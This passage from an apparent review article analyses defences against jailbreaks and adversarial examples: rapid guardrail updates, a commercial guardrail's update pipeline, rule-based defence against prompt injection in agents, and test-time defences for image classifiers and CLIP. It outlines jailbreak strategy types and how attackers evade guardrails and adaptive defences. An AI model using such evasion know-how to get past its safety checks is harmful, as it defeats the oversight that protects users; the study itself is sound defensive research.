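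Recalibration is necessary because attacks are much more common in the training data than in real traffic. Suppose half of the training prompts are attacks. If the guardrail's scores are accurate for that mixture, a prompt that scores 0.5 is as typical of attacks as of benign prompts, so in traffic where one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, it has only a 0.01% chance of being one. Even a prompt that scores 0.999 has only about a 9% chance. The operator therefore runs stored benign prompts through the new version and picks the threshold that flags the same share of them as before. Otherwise, an update might catch more attacks only because it flags more prompts of every kind.

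### Six strategies and five kinds of update

Peng and colleagues tested this idea on a benchmark they built from six automated jailbreak strategies. One uses another language model to reword a request until it succeeds. Each of the others disguises the request as a different task, asks the model to relax its rules, fills the prompt with examples, escalates gradually over a conversation, or encodes the text. They ran each strategy on 100 harmful requests to collect examples for the defender, and on another 100 to test the updated guardrail. They used a third set of 100 to test the guardrail against altered versions of each strategy that the defender had never seen, such as a different disguise or encoding.

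The jailbreaks targeted GPT-4o and two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard 2, an open guardrail with 8 billion parameters, screened the prompts, and another language model judged whether the answers were harmful. For each strategy, a language model with 70 billion parameters attempted up to 1,000 variants of the captured jailbreaks. The researchers then compared five ways of using the results.

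| Update | How it uses the jailbreaks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guardrail | Trains a low-rank correction to the guardrail's weights | Lowest attack success on both test sets |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks but not known benign prompts | Strong on the same strategies, clearly weaker on altered versions |
| Linear classifier | Trains on features from a small separate model | Clearly weaker on altered versions |
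| Examples in the guardrail's prompt | Shows the guardrail the five stored attacks most similar to each new prompt | Loses less on altered versions |
| Added reminder | Appends a short text to the user's prompt that steers the main model away from the attack | Sometimes better on altered versions |

Fine-tuning the guardrail on one captured example of each strategy cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered versions. These are relative reductions, averaged over the models. If a new strategy succeeded 100 times a day, the first cut would leave about one success every two and a half days and the second about six a day, so attackers who made a simple change would succeed about 16 times as often.

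Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. Across both test sets combined, the fine-tuned guardrail let through 12% of attacks without variants and about 1.3% with the full number of variants. Without variants, the researchers repeated the captured jailbreaks to make the training set just as large, so the benefit came from more varied examples rather than longer training. Variants roughly halved attack success for the text patterns and the linear classifier, but hardly reduced it for the added reminder.

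The quality of the variants mattered less than their number. Using the strongest model (405 billion parameters) instead of the weakest (8 billion) to write the variants cut attack success against the fine-tuned guardrail by about 40%, although the trend across the models in between was uneven. Many variants did not preserve the original approach or the harmful request, so some of the prompts that the guardrail learned to block were probably harmless.

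Even so, fine-tuning raised refusals of benign prompts only slightly, and by less than the other four updates did. The researchers had recalibrated the threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training set unchanged. The benign training prompts and the prompts used to measure refusals both came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, training on that collection may partly explain the small increase, and refusals could rise more on another operator's traffic. The training set also had only 5,000 to 6,000 benign prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about six of them would determine the threshold, too few to set it accurately.

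### What the approach assumes

Rapid response needs some jailbreaks to succeed before it can adapt, so the first uses of a new one get through, as they do with Piet and colleagues' monitor. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognise a harmful answer only after the model has sent it, for example because the check is too slow to run while the model is writing or because a person has to do it.

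Updating a guardrail after a jailbreak succeeds is tolerable only if a single failure does little harm. An update on the second day prevents most of the damage if an attacker needs weeks of help from the model, but if one answer is enough, it protects only against later attackers. The researchers also point out that it matters who finds a jailbreak first and what they use it for. Operators benefit if most people who discover jailbreaks report them, or try them on something trivial, before anybody uses them for something dangerous.

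The benchmark also skips the first step of the cycle by giving the defender an example of every strategy. The altered versions are fixed in advance, and the researchers warn that attackers who know the response method may find ways to exploit it.

### Treating unfamiliar prompts as attacks

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate the first step. They began by measuring how well a fixed guardrail handles unfamiliar attacks. A version of Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. When the same requests were rewritten in three different ways, it caught 50%, 20% and 12% of them.

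Their own guardrail is a small language model, GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. It classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe and separately checks whether the prompt is unfamiliar. Let f(x) be the features of prompt x, μ the average features of a class, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance from the prompt to the class is

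d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

This is called the Mahalanobis distance, and it measures differences relative to the normal spread. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4. A prompt 4 units from the average on the first feature has a distance of 4, while one 4 units away on the second has a distance of 1. The system labels a prompt unfamiliar if its distance to the nearer class is greater than that of 99% of training prompts.

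In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, this check found about 95% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. Those figures imply that it flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, a million ordinary prompts a day would produce about 35,000 false alarms. The test was fairly easy. The training prompts were all shorter than 100 characters, so the check may partly have learned to detect length, and the system had already been trained to separate 17,176 other jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

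When the system finds an unfamiliar prompt, it immediately trains a low-rank correction on it. For each type of jailbreak, the researchers fed in about 50 flagged examples one at a time and tested the guardrail on 50 others. The guardrail reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard updated in the same way. The slowest type took 38 updates. Each update took 0.6 seconds, compared with two seconds for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard.

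The updates hardly affected the guardrail's earlier abilities. F1 on the 954 ordinary prompts, about two thirds of them harmful, stayed within 0.4 points after every update and ended at 85%, compared with 80% for Llama Guard. That gap is weak evidence about forgetting, because Yang and colleagues had trained their guardrail on prompts from the same dataset. Their comparison of update methods is better evidence. Fine-tuning all the weights also gave a median detection rate of 100% on new jailbreaks but left F1 on the ordinary prompts at 80%.

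In another test, one guardrail learned all ten types in sequence and caught every test example of each. But the researchers tested each type during its own round of updates, so the result doesn't show whether the guardrail still caught the first type after learning the tenth.

A more serious problem is that every prompt used for the updates was a jailbreak. A guardrail that learned to block anything unfamiliar would have scored 100%, and the ordinary prompts used to check for forgetting wouldn't have revealed this, because they were familiar. The experiment doesn't show what happens to the unusual but benign prompts in real traffic, such as questions in a rare language or long passages of code. If the system assumed these were attacks, each one would train the guardrail to block more prompts like it. Staff could check them first, but would soon use up their 50 labels a day.

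### A guardrail that an operator updates in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated a commercial guardrail since April 2026. The guardrail has 1.7 billion parameters and belongs to Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, so they are describing their employer's product.

The system handles two kinds of failure. In the first, attackers put a familiar harmful request into a new form. Sangfor's security staff collect these jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums. In the second, the wording is ordinary but the guardrail never learned that the subject is harmful. For example, a bank noticed that the guardrail let through requests for help with gambling.

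To find unfamiliar subjects automatically, the system gives each conversation a novelty score. A separate model turns the conversation x into a list of features φ(x). The system finds the k = 10 most similar training examples x′ and averages the distances:

s(x) = (1/k) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If five of the neighbours have a cosine of 0.9 and the other five have 0.7, the score is 0.2. The system also scores each training example against the rest of the training set, and it keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of those examples. It then groups similar conversations, and staff look at a group once it reaches 30 members.

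Grouping saves staff a lot of reading. If traffic resembled the training data, about 10,000 of a million daily prompts would pass the threshold, far more than staff could check one by one. But grouping delays the response to rare harms. A new kind of request that arrives five times a day takes six days to form a group of 30.

Once staff confirm a threat, they supply a description and at least 30 examples. The rest of the round is mostly automatic.

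1. Several language models expand the examples to about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmful and half benign. For a new jailbreak technique, they work out how it changes a text and apply the same change to harmful and benign requests that staff have already labelled. For a new subject, they write harmful requests and harmless ones on the same topic.
2. Another model checks each label against the staff's description and returns faulty prompts for rewriting.
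3. The current guardrail classifies each prompt eight times. The system calls a prompt hard if the guardrail makes any mistake or its average confidence is 80% or less. It keeps all the hard prompts and some of the easy ones.
4. A new guardrail trains on this set and the sets from all earlier rounds, starting from the original language model.
5. The system releases the new version if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and no earlier threat has lost more than five points. If F1 is below 90%, the system generates new data. In the remaining cases it tries a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. After two failures, staff take over.

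The benign half of the data addresses the weakness in the AdaptiveGuard experiment. Because the data includes both harmless and harmful requests in the new form, the guardrail can't succeed by blocking every request in that form.

The third step shifts the training towards the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail misses most of a new kind of attack, and 1,200 of the 2,000 harmful prompts are hard but only 400 of the 2,000 benign ones are. The system keeps all the hard prompts and adds some easy ones. In the class the guardrail handles badly, here the harmful prompts, it adds a quarter as many easy prompts as hard ones, and in the other class it adds half as many. This gives 1,500 harmful and 600 benign prompts, or 2,100 of the original 4,000. In the two threats the researchers examined, this gave about the same F1 as training on everything, so its main benefit is a smaller training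 set.

A round takes about 16 hours: two for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the examples, five to generate the data, three to check it and six to train. Reinforcement learning, when needed, adds about eight hours. Updating the guardrail by hand used to take 40 to 90 hours. From April to June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and the system closed 14 of them. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate the prompts are weak in such languages.

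The table gives F1 on six of the threats, in the order in which the guardrail learned them.

| Threat | Before any update | When learned | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| False claims about territory | 21.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
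| Mathematical notation | 58.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The guardrail kept almost all of its performance on earlier threats over six rounds, probably because each new version was also trained on the earlier data. Its scores on six public safety benchmarks changed little too. But the release rule compares each version only with the one before it, so the score on an earlier threat could fall several points in every round without blocking a release. That didn't happen here, but comparing each version with the best earlier score would be safer.

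The test prompts came from Sangfor's own traffic and staff. The researchers also tried published versions of the three jailbreak techniques, which the system hadn't been trained on, and F1 after the last update was between 92.4% and 97.1%. Those test sets contain only attacks, so false alarms can't lower the score, and F1 equals 2R/(1 + R), where R is the share of attacks caught. A score of 92.4% therefore means that the guardrail caught about 86% of the attacks, compared with about 56% of the same attacks before the updates.

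### The effect on benign traffic

Ming and colleagues give false positive rates for two of the threats. After the guardrail learned each threat, the rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5% on gambling and from 66.9% to 1.7% on role-play. F1 alone would have hidden the problem on role-play, where the original guardrail scored 84% despite blocking two thirds of the harmless requests. Its F1 was high because it also blocked nearly all the harmful requests, and the test set had twice as many harmful requests as harmless ones.

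These rates come from tests designed to be difficult. The benign prompts include ones that the guardrail had wrongly flagged in production, so the starting rates are higher than they would be on ordinary traffic. Rates on ordinary traffic after the updates should also be lower than 1.5%, but these tests don't measure how much lower. Some of the tests are also small. The one on dangerous safety advice has only 56 benign prompts, so even if the guardrail flagged none of them, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 5%.

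The comparison with AdaptiveGuard shows why Sangfor doesn't rely on unfamiliar wording alone. On false claims about territory and dangerous safety advice, AdaptiveGuard's check detected nothing unusual and never started an update, so its F1 stayed at 18.8% and 70.1%, respectively. On the other four threats, it flagged 20% to 60% of the prompts and did adapt, helped by the researchers letting it train on all the data their own system had generated.

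### New rules instead of new weights

An operator can also respond by adding detection rules. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this to protect agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. It addresses prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but a web page or file that the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions.

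The defence starts with 24 rules. Some are short programs that search for suspicious text, and others are instructions for a language model that judges the text. When an attack gets through, a language model proposes a new rule, and a program tests it on stored attacks and benign texts. If the rule misses too many attacks or flags too many benign texts, the model tries again. Operators can read accepted rules and delete them later.

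On a set of new attacks, the original rules let 77% to 80% succeed, depending on the agent. Four new rules reduced this to about 39%. A stricter test used separate attacks for writing the rules and measuring the result. As nine families of attack arrived in turn, new rules raised detection from 16% to 30%, while false positives stayed at 1.6%. Most of the new attacks still got through. When the system was given all the missed attacks at once, it produced no acceptable rule because the attacks had too little in common. The rules seem to work best when each one targets a narrow group of attacks.

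Liang and colleagues also let an attacker respond to the update. The attacker could read the four new rules and had five attempts at rewriting each blocked attack, learning each time only whether the defence had caught it. Of the 113 blocked attacks, 50 contained text that the attacker couldn't change without giving up the attack's goal. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 past the defence. The researchers then gave those 38 to the system, and after one further update the defence caught them all.

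This shows that the defence can recover, but not how long the recovery lasts. The update used the same 38 attacks as the test, and the attacker didn't get another turn. The update also raised the false positive rate from 0.4% to 2.0%. On a million harmless texts a day, that would be 20,000 false alarms instead of 4,000. If each round against a persistent attacker raised the rate as much, the operator could tolerate only a few rounds.

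### Update times and search times

An operator can usefully compare the time an update takes with the time an attacker needs to find the next jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak (one that works for many different requests) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also cites Anthropic's model card for Claude Fable 5, which reports that AISI found a jailbreak for single messages within hours and extended it to longer tasks with tools within days.

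Testers have also needed much longer to find jailbreaks. CNAS quotes a January 2026 result in which testers spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's defences, and found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. In February, AISI developed an automated method that needs only the model's responses, and CNAS says it has made jailbreaks easier to find. The models and defences differed between these tests, so the figures don't measure how much faster the method is.

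Let a be the hours an attacker needs to find a new jailbreak after an update, and u the hours from its first use until the next update blocks it. If the attacker starts searching only when the old jailbreak stops working, the share of time with a working jailbreak is

u/(a + u)

The table uses six hours for AISI's search and 16 hours for one of Sangfor's shorter rounds. The two figures come from different guardrails, so the results are illustrations, not estimates for either company.

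| Search time | Time until the update | Share of time with a working jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2 hours | 25% |
| 6 hours | 16 hours | 73% |
| 6 hours | 16 hours, plus 24 to notice the jailbreak | 87% |
| 40 hours | 16 hours | 29% |
| 1,700 hours | 16 hours | 1% |

If finding a jailbreak takes six hours and an update takes 16, an attacker who searches for the next jailbreak while the current one still works would always have one ready. But few attackers have AISI's skill, and each update may make the next jailbreak harder to find.

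The time it takes to notice a jailbreak can matter more than the time it takes to train on it. Sangfor's 16 hours are counted from when staff begin to confirm a threat, and AdaptiveGuard's 0.6 seconds from when the system has flagged the prompt, so neither figure includes the time taken to notice the attack. By default, CAITLYN waits an hour between attempts to write new rules and makes at most ten attempts a day, so that a flood of attacks can't run up the operator's costs.

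### What developers disclose

Sangfor's account gives the duration of each stage, the rule for releasing a new version and the one threat that the system failed to close. The Anthropic statements that CNAS quotes instead cover how long the safeguards withstood testing, and a decision to make Fable 5's safeguards cautious even though they would sometimes block benign requests. That decision accepts more false alarms from the start so that jailbreaks take longer to find. Neither the decision nor *Rapid Response* shows how quickly Anthropic can block a jailbreak that somebody has found. *Rapid Response* tested public guardrails rather than Anthropic's own, although some of its authors worked at the company.

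The Fable 5 case also shows that an operator may not get to finish an update. According to CNAS, researchers at Amazon and other companies reported a jailbreak within days of the model's release in June 2026. Anthropic described the jailbreak as potentially narrow and not universal, but the US government treated it as serious. When Anthropic neither fixed it immediately nor withdrew the model, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic then cut off all public access. The model was still unavailable on 26 June.

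CNAS recommends that the government judge each jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works for, whether it works in long tasks, how dangerous the answers are and how many people can reproduce it. An operator could use the same criteria to decide what to do during the 16 hours or more that an update takes. The operator can leave the model running if the jailbreak is narrow and the answers are not very dangerous. If the jailbreak is universal and the answers are dangerous, the operator may have to restrict access to verified users or switch the model off until the new guardrail is ready.

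## Does adapting at test time stop adversarial examples?

If a guardrail update takes 16 hours, attackers can use a new jailbreak for at least that long. A classifier that adapted to each input before classifying it would avoid this delay. Researchers have studied this idea mainly with image classifiers, where attackers make small changes to an image's pixels. The attacker normally uses the classifier's weights to work out which changes to make. If the classifier adapts to each image, pixel changes designed for the original weights may no longer work.

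So far, most of the protection from adapting at test time has disappeared when researchers designed attacks that take the adaptation into account. Training a classifier before deployment to resist attacks has held up better.

### Changing the input or the model

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, divide these defences into those that alter the input and those that alter the model. Hedge defence, which Wu and others proposed in 2021, alters the input:

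1. An image arrives, and the defence adds a little random noise.
2. It computes the classifier's loss for each class in turn, as if that class were the right answer, and adds up the losses.
3. It changes the pixels slightly to increase the total. It does this 20 times, without moving any colour value by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
4. The original classifier labels the result.

The idea is that wrong predictions are less stable than correct ones, so these changes should weaken a wrong prediction and leave a correct one mostly unchanged.

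Closed-loop control, which another group proposed in 2021, alters the model:

1. Before deployment, developers learn a compressed description of what each layer of the network normally outputs.
2. When an image arrives, the defence compresses each layer's output and reconstructs it. A large difference suggests that the output is abnormal.
3. It adds an adjustable offset to each layer's output, and uses gradient descent to find offsets that reduce the differences.
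4. The network classifies the image with those offsets in place.

### Why attacks on the static model are a weak test

Both defences follow a fixed procedure. Hedge defence changes an image x to T(x) and passes it to the original, static classifier f, so the whole system computes f(T(x)). An attacker who knows the procedure can run it on any altered image before sending it. If the procedure includes random noise, the attacker can average over many runs.

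Suppose a static classifier recognises a dog when 2a + b is positive, where a and b are two features of the image, and adaptation changes this score to a + 2b. A picture of a dog has a = b = 1, and an attacker can lower the features by a total of 1.6. The best attack on the static classifier lowers a to −0.6, which gives a score of −0.2, so the classifier misses the dog. The adapted classifier gives the same altered picture a score of 1.4 and classifies it correctly. But an attacker who knows about the adaptation can lower b to −0.6 instead, which reduces the adapted score to −0.2. The adapted classifier is therefore as easy to fool as the static one, and testing only the first attack would wrongly suggest that adaptation works.

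Numerical problems can also hide a defence's weakness. Many attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, which may vanish or explode when it passes through dozens of optimisation steps. The attack then fails even though a harmful alteration exists. The anti-adversary defence, for example, changes each image to raise the classifier's confidence in the class it already predicts. This almost never changes the prediction, so it can rarely correct a wrong one. The defence seemed to help because it made the confidence scores useless to attacks that rely on them. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that uses only the predicted class, robust accuracy (the share of attacked images that the model classifies correctly) was 66.6% with or without the defence, compared with the 79.2% its developers had reported.

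Another problem was that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, returns the original image by default if it can't fool the static model. So when the static model is already fairly robust, most of the images researchers then give the adaptive defence are unaltered. One defence scored 60.9% on AutoAttack's images, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used an attack that alters every image. Its static model scored 53.9%.

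### Nine defences tested again

Croce and colleagues tested nine defences on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew how each defence worked and could change every colour value by up to 8, or up to 2 for closed-loop control. The table gives robust accuracy, and its last column compares how long each defence and its static model take to classify an image.

| Defence | What it changes | Reported earlier | New test | Static model | Time |
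|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer based on a differential equation | Model | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | Model | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Hedge defence | Input | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | Input | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | Input | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Learned purification objective | Input | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
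| AID-purifier | Input | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversal using image similarity | Input | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Denoising with a generative model | Input | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Four of the defences made their static model less robust, and one made no difference. The denoising method improved its static model from 0% to 33.7%, but several adversarially trained static models scored around 60% without the extra computation. The test may have been slightly unfair to the reversal method because it used batches of 50 images instead of the original 512.

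The measured robustness of closed-loop control depended heavily on the attack used. Its developers reported about 50% accuracy under attack and argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible. Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence and got 34.5% with an attack on the static model. An attack of the same length that used an approximate gradient for the adapted model reduced this to 9.5%, and a stronger version reduced it to 5.6%.

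For the same reason, hedge defence had looked better than it was. On one adversarially trained classifier, it seemed to raise robust accuracy from 45.0% to 54.1% when the attack targeted the static model. Robust accuracy was 45.2% when the evaluation used the stronger of two attacks on each image, one of which targeted the defence.

These are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. The study also covers only small images and defences published by early 2022. Croce and colleagues still considered adaptive defences promising, but none of the nine they tested clearly improved on the best static models.

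### Counterattacks on CLIP

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied similar ideas to the vision-language model CLIP. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found that adding a little random noise to an image changes CLIP's features less if the image has been attacked. Their defence, test-time counterattacks (TTC), treats a small change as a sign that an image may have been attacked.

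1. It adds random noise of up to 4 to each colour value, and measures how far the image's features move relative to their length.
2. If they move by at least 20%, it treats the image as ordinary and classifies it with the noise.
3. Otherwise, it takes two to five gradient steps that push the features as far as possible from where they started, again within a limit of 4.
4. It averages the changes from all the steps, giving later ones much more weight, and classifies the result.

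When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 1, the average robust accuracy over 16 datasets rose from 2.7% to 39.2%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. With changes of up to 4, robust accuracy was 20.6%. The stronger counterattack used in that test reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 59.7% to 34.0%.

The attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights but not that the user would run a counterattack. Xing and colleagues describe how an adaptive attack could work but give no results for one. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) ran adaptive attacks on TTC and on their own defence. Their defence makes five copies of an image by flipping or rotating it, and measures how each copy's features differ from the original's. If the differences point in nearly the same direction, it treats the image as attacked and shifts the image's features by seven times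 the average difference.

Against an ordinary attack with changes of up to 4, ATAC reached 80.9% robust accuracy over 13 datasets, but only 60.2% on unattacked images. A defence shouldn't make attacked images easier to classify than ordinary ones. Su and Balogh suggest that the attack reveals the correct class. It uses the true label to push an image's features directly away from that class, and ATAC estimates this direction and reverses it. When the attack pushed images towards a chosen wrong class, ATAC's accuracy on six datasets fell from 81.4% to 35.4%.

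The attacker could also change every colour value by up to 127.5, which is enough to turn every picture into the same plain grey square. No classifier could score above 10% on such squares, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. ATAC scored 98%, so this attack was far from the strongest possible one, and its failure is almost no evidence of robustness.

The next table gives average accuracy on six datasets with changes of up to 4. For each defence, the adaptive attack is the more effective of the two that Su and Balogh tried. The table includes PMG-AFT, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images, for comparison. PMG-AFT doesn't adapt during use, so a normal attack on its weights already targets the whole system.

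| Defence | Ordinary images | Attack on undefended CLIP | Attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TTC | 54.7% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ATAC | 57.3% | 76.7% | 7.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 34.1% | Not applicable | 7.6% |

Under an adaptive attack, TTC loses nearly all its protection and ATAC loses about nine tenths. ATAC is then about as robust as PMG-AFT and much more accurate on ordinary images. However, ATAC's developers designed the attack themselves, and others might find a stronger one. The developers also count the time an adaptive attack takes as a benefit of the defence, but 0.65 seconds per image is unlikely to deter an attacker.

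Much of the later work still assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) varies the strength of the correction from image to image. It measures how far weak and strong noise move an image's features, and divides the increase by the smaller movement to get a ratio r. It then averages the features of copies of the image with added noise of size 0.03 + 0.042r, and moves the image's features towards that average and past it. If weak noise moves the features by 0.2 and strong noise by 0.5, r is 1.5 and the noise size is 0.093. Robust accuracy stayed near 60% as the permitted change grew from 1 to 16, but the researchers computed every attack before applying the defence. An attacker who knew the formula could search for images with a low r, which the defence would correct only slightly or not at all.

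*Beyond False Stability* (2026) argues that this kind of test is realistic because anyone can download CLIP, but an attacker may not know what a particular operator has added to it. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which adjusts the strength of a counterattack to each image, makes the same assumption. The assumption is reasonable for attackers who reuse images made to fool standard CLIP. It becomes less reasonable as a defence becomes widely used, and Malik and colleagues have published their code.

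### Tuning the prompt for each image

Other defences leave the image unchanged and tune CLIP's text prompt, as TPT does. TPT lowers the entropy of the average prediction over many altered views of the image. This entropy equals the average entropy of the separate predictions plus a term for how much they disagree. If one view gives "dog" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.69. The separate predictions each have an entropy of 0.33, and their disagreement adds 0.37 (figures are rounded).

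Reducing disagreement between views is harmful if the attack still affects some of them, because the update pulls the good predictions towards the bad ones. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops the disagreement term and lowers only the entropy of each separate prediction. It then combines the predictions, giving more weight to views whose features resemble those of other views. *TAPT* (2024) also tunes a prompt for every test image, while *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) uses the model's attention to find parts of the image that the attack hasn't affected.

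In Su and Balogh's comparison on 13 datasets, robust accuracy was 33.1% for R-TPT and 19.7% for TTC. The attack again targeted undefended CLIP, so 33.1% is an upper limit on R-TPT's robust accuracy. Classifying 1,000 images on one graphics card took 916 seconds with R-TPT, 21 seconds with TTC and under four seconds with CLIP alone.

### Adversarial training

Developers can instead make the classifier itself harder to fool before they deploy it. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that minimise the average of

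max L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ of size at most ε

where L is the loss and y the correct label. In each round, the developers

1. take a batch of labelled images,
2. use PGD to find a harmful change to each image, and
3. update the weights to classify the altered images correctly.

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about 11 gradient computations per update instead of one, but the finished model classifies images as fast as a normally trained one. Its developers assumed during training that the attacker knew the weights, so its robustness doesn't depend on keeping a procedure secret. Scores still fall when attacks improve, but usually by less than for defences that adapt at test time. Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 62.5% in their own tests and 59.2% in Croce and colleagues' tests.

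Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change used in training, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It also needs far more examples than ordinary training, as Schmidt and colleagues showed, so an operator can't do it from scratch with five labelled images of a new class.

### Few labels on robust features

An operator can get around the shortage of labels by training a robust network on other classes in advance. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2019) does this with a method called adversarial querying, which adds an attack to meta-learning. For each practice task, the developers

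1. fine-tune the network on an ordinary support set,
2. attack the query images, using the fine-tuned network's weights, and
3. change the starting weights so that fine-tuning produces a network that classifies the attacked images correctly.

If each attack takes n steps, training takes n + 1 times as many gradient steps as normal meta-learning.

Meta-learning may not be necessary. In 2022, Subramanya and Pirsiavash reported that ordinary adversarial training on the original classes, followed by a nearest-centroid classifier for the new ones, matched or beat more complicated methods.

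Adapting with a few labels can stop adversarial examples if the network limits how far an attack can move an image's features. Suppose the classifier picks the class whose average features are closest to the image's. Let d₁ be the distance to the right class's average, d₂ the distance to the nearest wrong class's average, and r the furthest an attack can move the features. After the attack, the distance to the right average is at most d₁ + r and the distance to any wrong average is at least d₂ − r, so the prediction can't change if 2r is less than d₂ − d₁. With distances of 2 and 5, the image is safe as long as r is below 1.5. The few labels only determine the class averages, while r depends on the network, which developers can train on plenty of data from other classes.

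Reducing r can also make classes harder to tell apart. Xing and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning made CLIP's features orders of magnitude less sensitive to random changes in pixels. They think this makes the model more robust but also less able to distinguish fine details. If images of different classes end up with similar features, d₂ − d₁ shrinks along with r.

Robustness also transfers only partly to new classes. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned PMG-AFT on attacked images from Tiny ImageNet. With changes of up to 1, its robust accuracy was 46.1% on that dataset but averaged 28.8% on 16 others. On ordinary images from those 16, it scored 42.3%, compared with 61.5% for the original CLIP. These models used text descriptions instead of labelled examples, so a few labels per class might improve the results. Continual Adversarial Defense also relies on a frozen feature extractor,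 but leaves the original classifier open to attack.

### Declining to classify

All these methods assume that an attacker can make only small changes. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allow any test image, but let the classifier decline to label some. Their algorithm, Rejectron, is given the whole unlabelled test set before it decides which images to reject.

1. It trains a classifier h on n labelled images.
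2. A set of n test images arrives. An attacker who knows h, the training images and the algorithm may have replaced any number of them.
3. The algorithm looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on every training image but disagrees with it on as many test images as possible.
4. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test set, it rejects the images they disagree on and returns to step 3 with the rest.
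5. Otherwise, it stops and uses h to label the images that remain.

The proof assumes that some classifier of this type labels every image correctly. That classifier agrees with h on the training images, so it is always a candidate in step 3. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test set, the search would find at least that much disagreement and the algorithm wouldn't stop. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training image, and untouched test images come from the same source, so it should reject few of those too.

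Let d be the VC dimension. With probability at least 1 − δ (δ now stands for the chance of failure), the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong and the share it rejects unnecessarily are each at most

ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

For d = 10 and 95% confidence, this gives the following limits.

| Labelled training images, with as many unlabelled test images | Limit on each share |
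|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% |

No earlier method had this kind of guarantee for arbitrary test inputs, but the guarantee requires far more than a few labels. With 2,560 features in the last layer and a million images, the limit is about 33%.

The operator can reduce errors by rejecting more images. With d = 10 and a million images, an error limit of 0.1% raises the limit on unnecessary rejections to 42%, while an error limit of 10% lowers it to 0.4%. The algorithm may also reject every image that the attacker changed. If the attacker changed 30% of a million test images, the 2% guarantee would allow the algorithm to reject up to 32% of the million. Somebody would have to examine the rejected images or leave them unclassified.

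Goldwasser and colleagues illustrated why the classifier needs to see the test images together. They trained classifiers on eight lowercase handwritten letters, found one misclassified example of each, and filled half of a test set with barely altered copies of these examples. A method that judged each image separately failed on the copies because each one looked normal. A simplified version of their own method, which rejected images that were easy to tell apart from the training images, achieved low error with few unnecessary rejections. When they replaced the copies with capital letters, this method rejected mostly capitals. Such a classifier may therefore reject harmless images just because they differ from the training images.

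The guarantee depends on the correct labels staying the same and on test images arriving in large batches. It also weakens if no classifier is perfect. If the best one misclassifies a fraction η of images, both before and after the attack, no method can guarantee that errors and unnecessary rejections will both be below √(η/8), which is about 8% when η = 5%. The guarantee still holds if an attacker adds images to the training set, provided their labels are correct.

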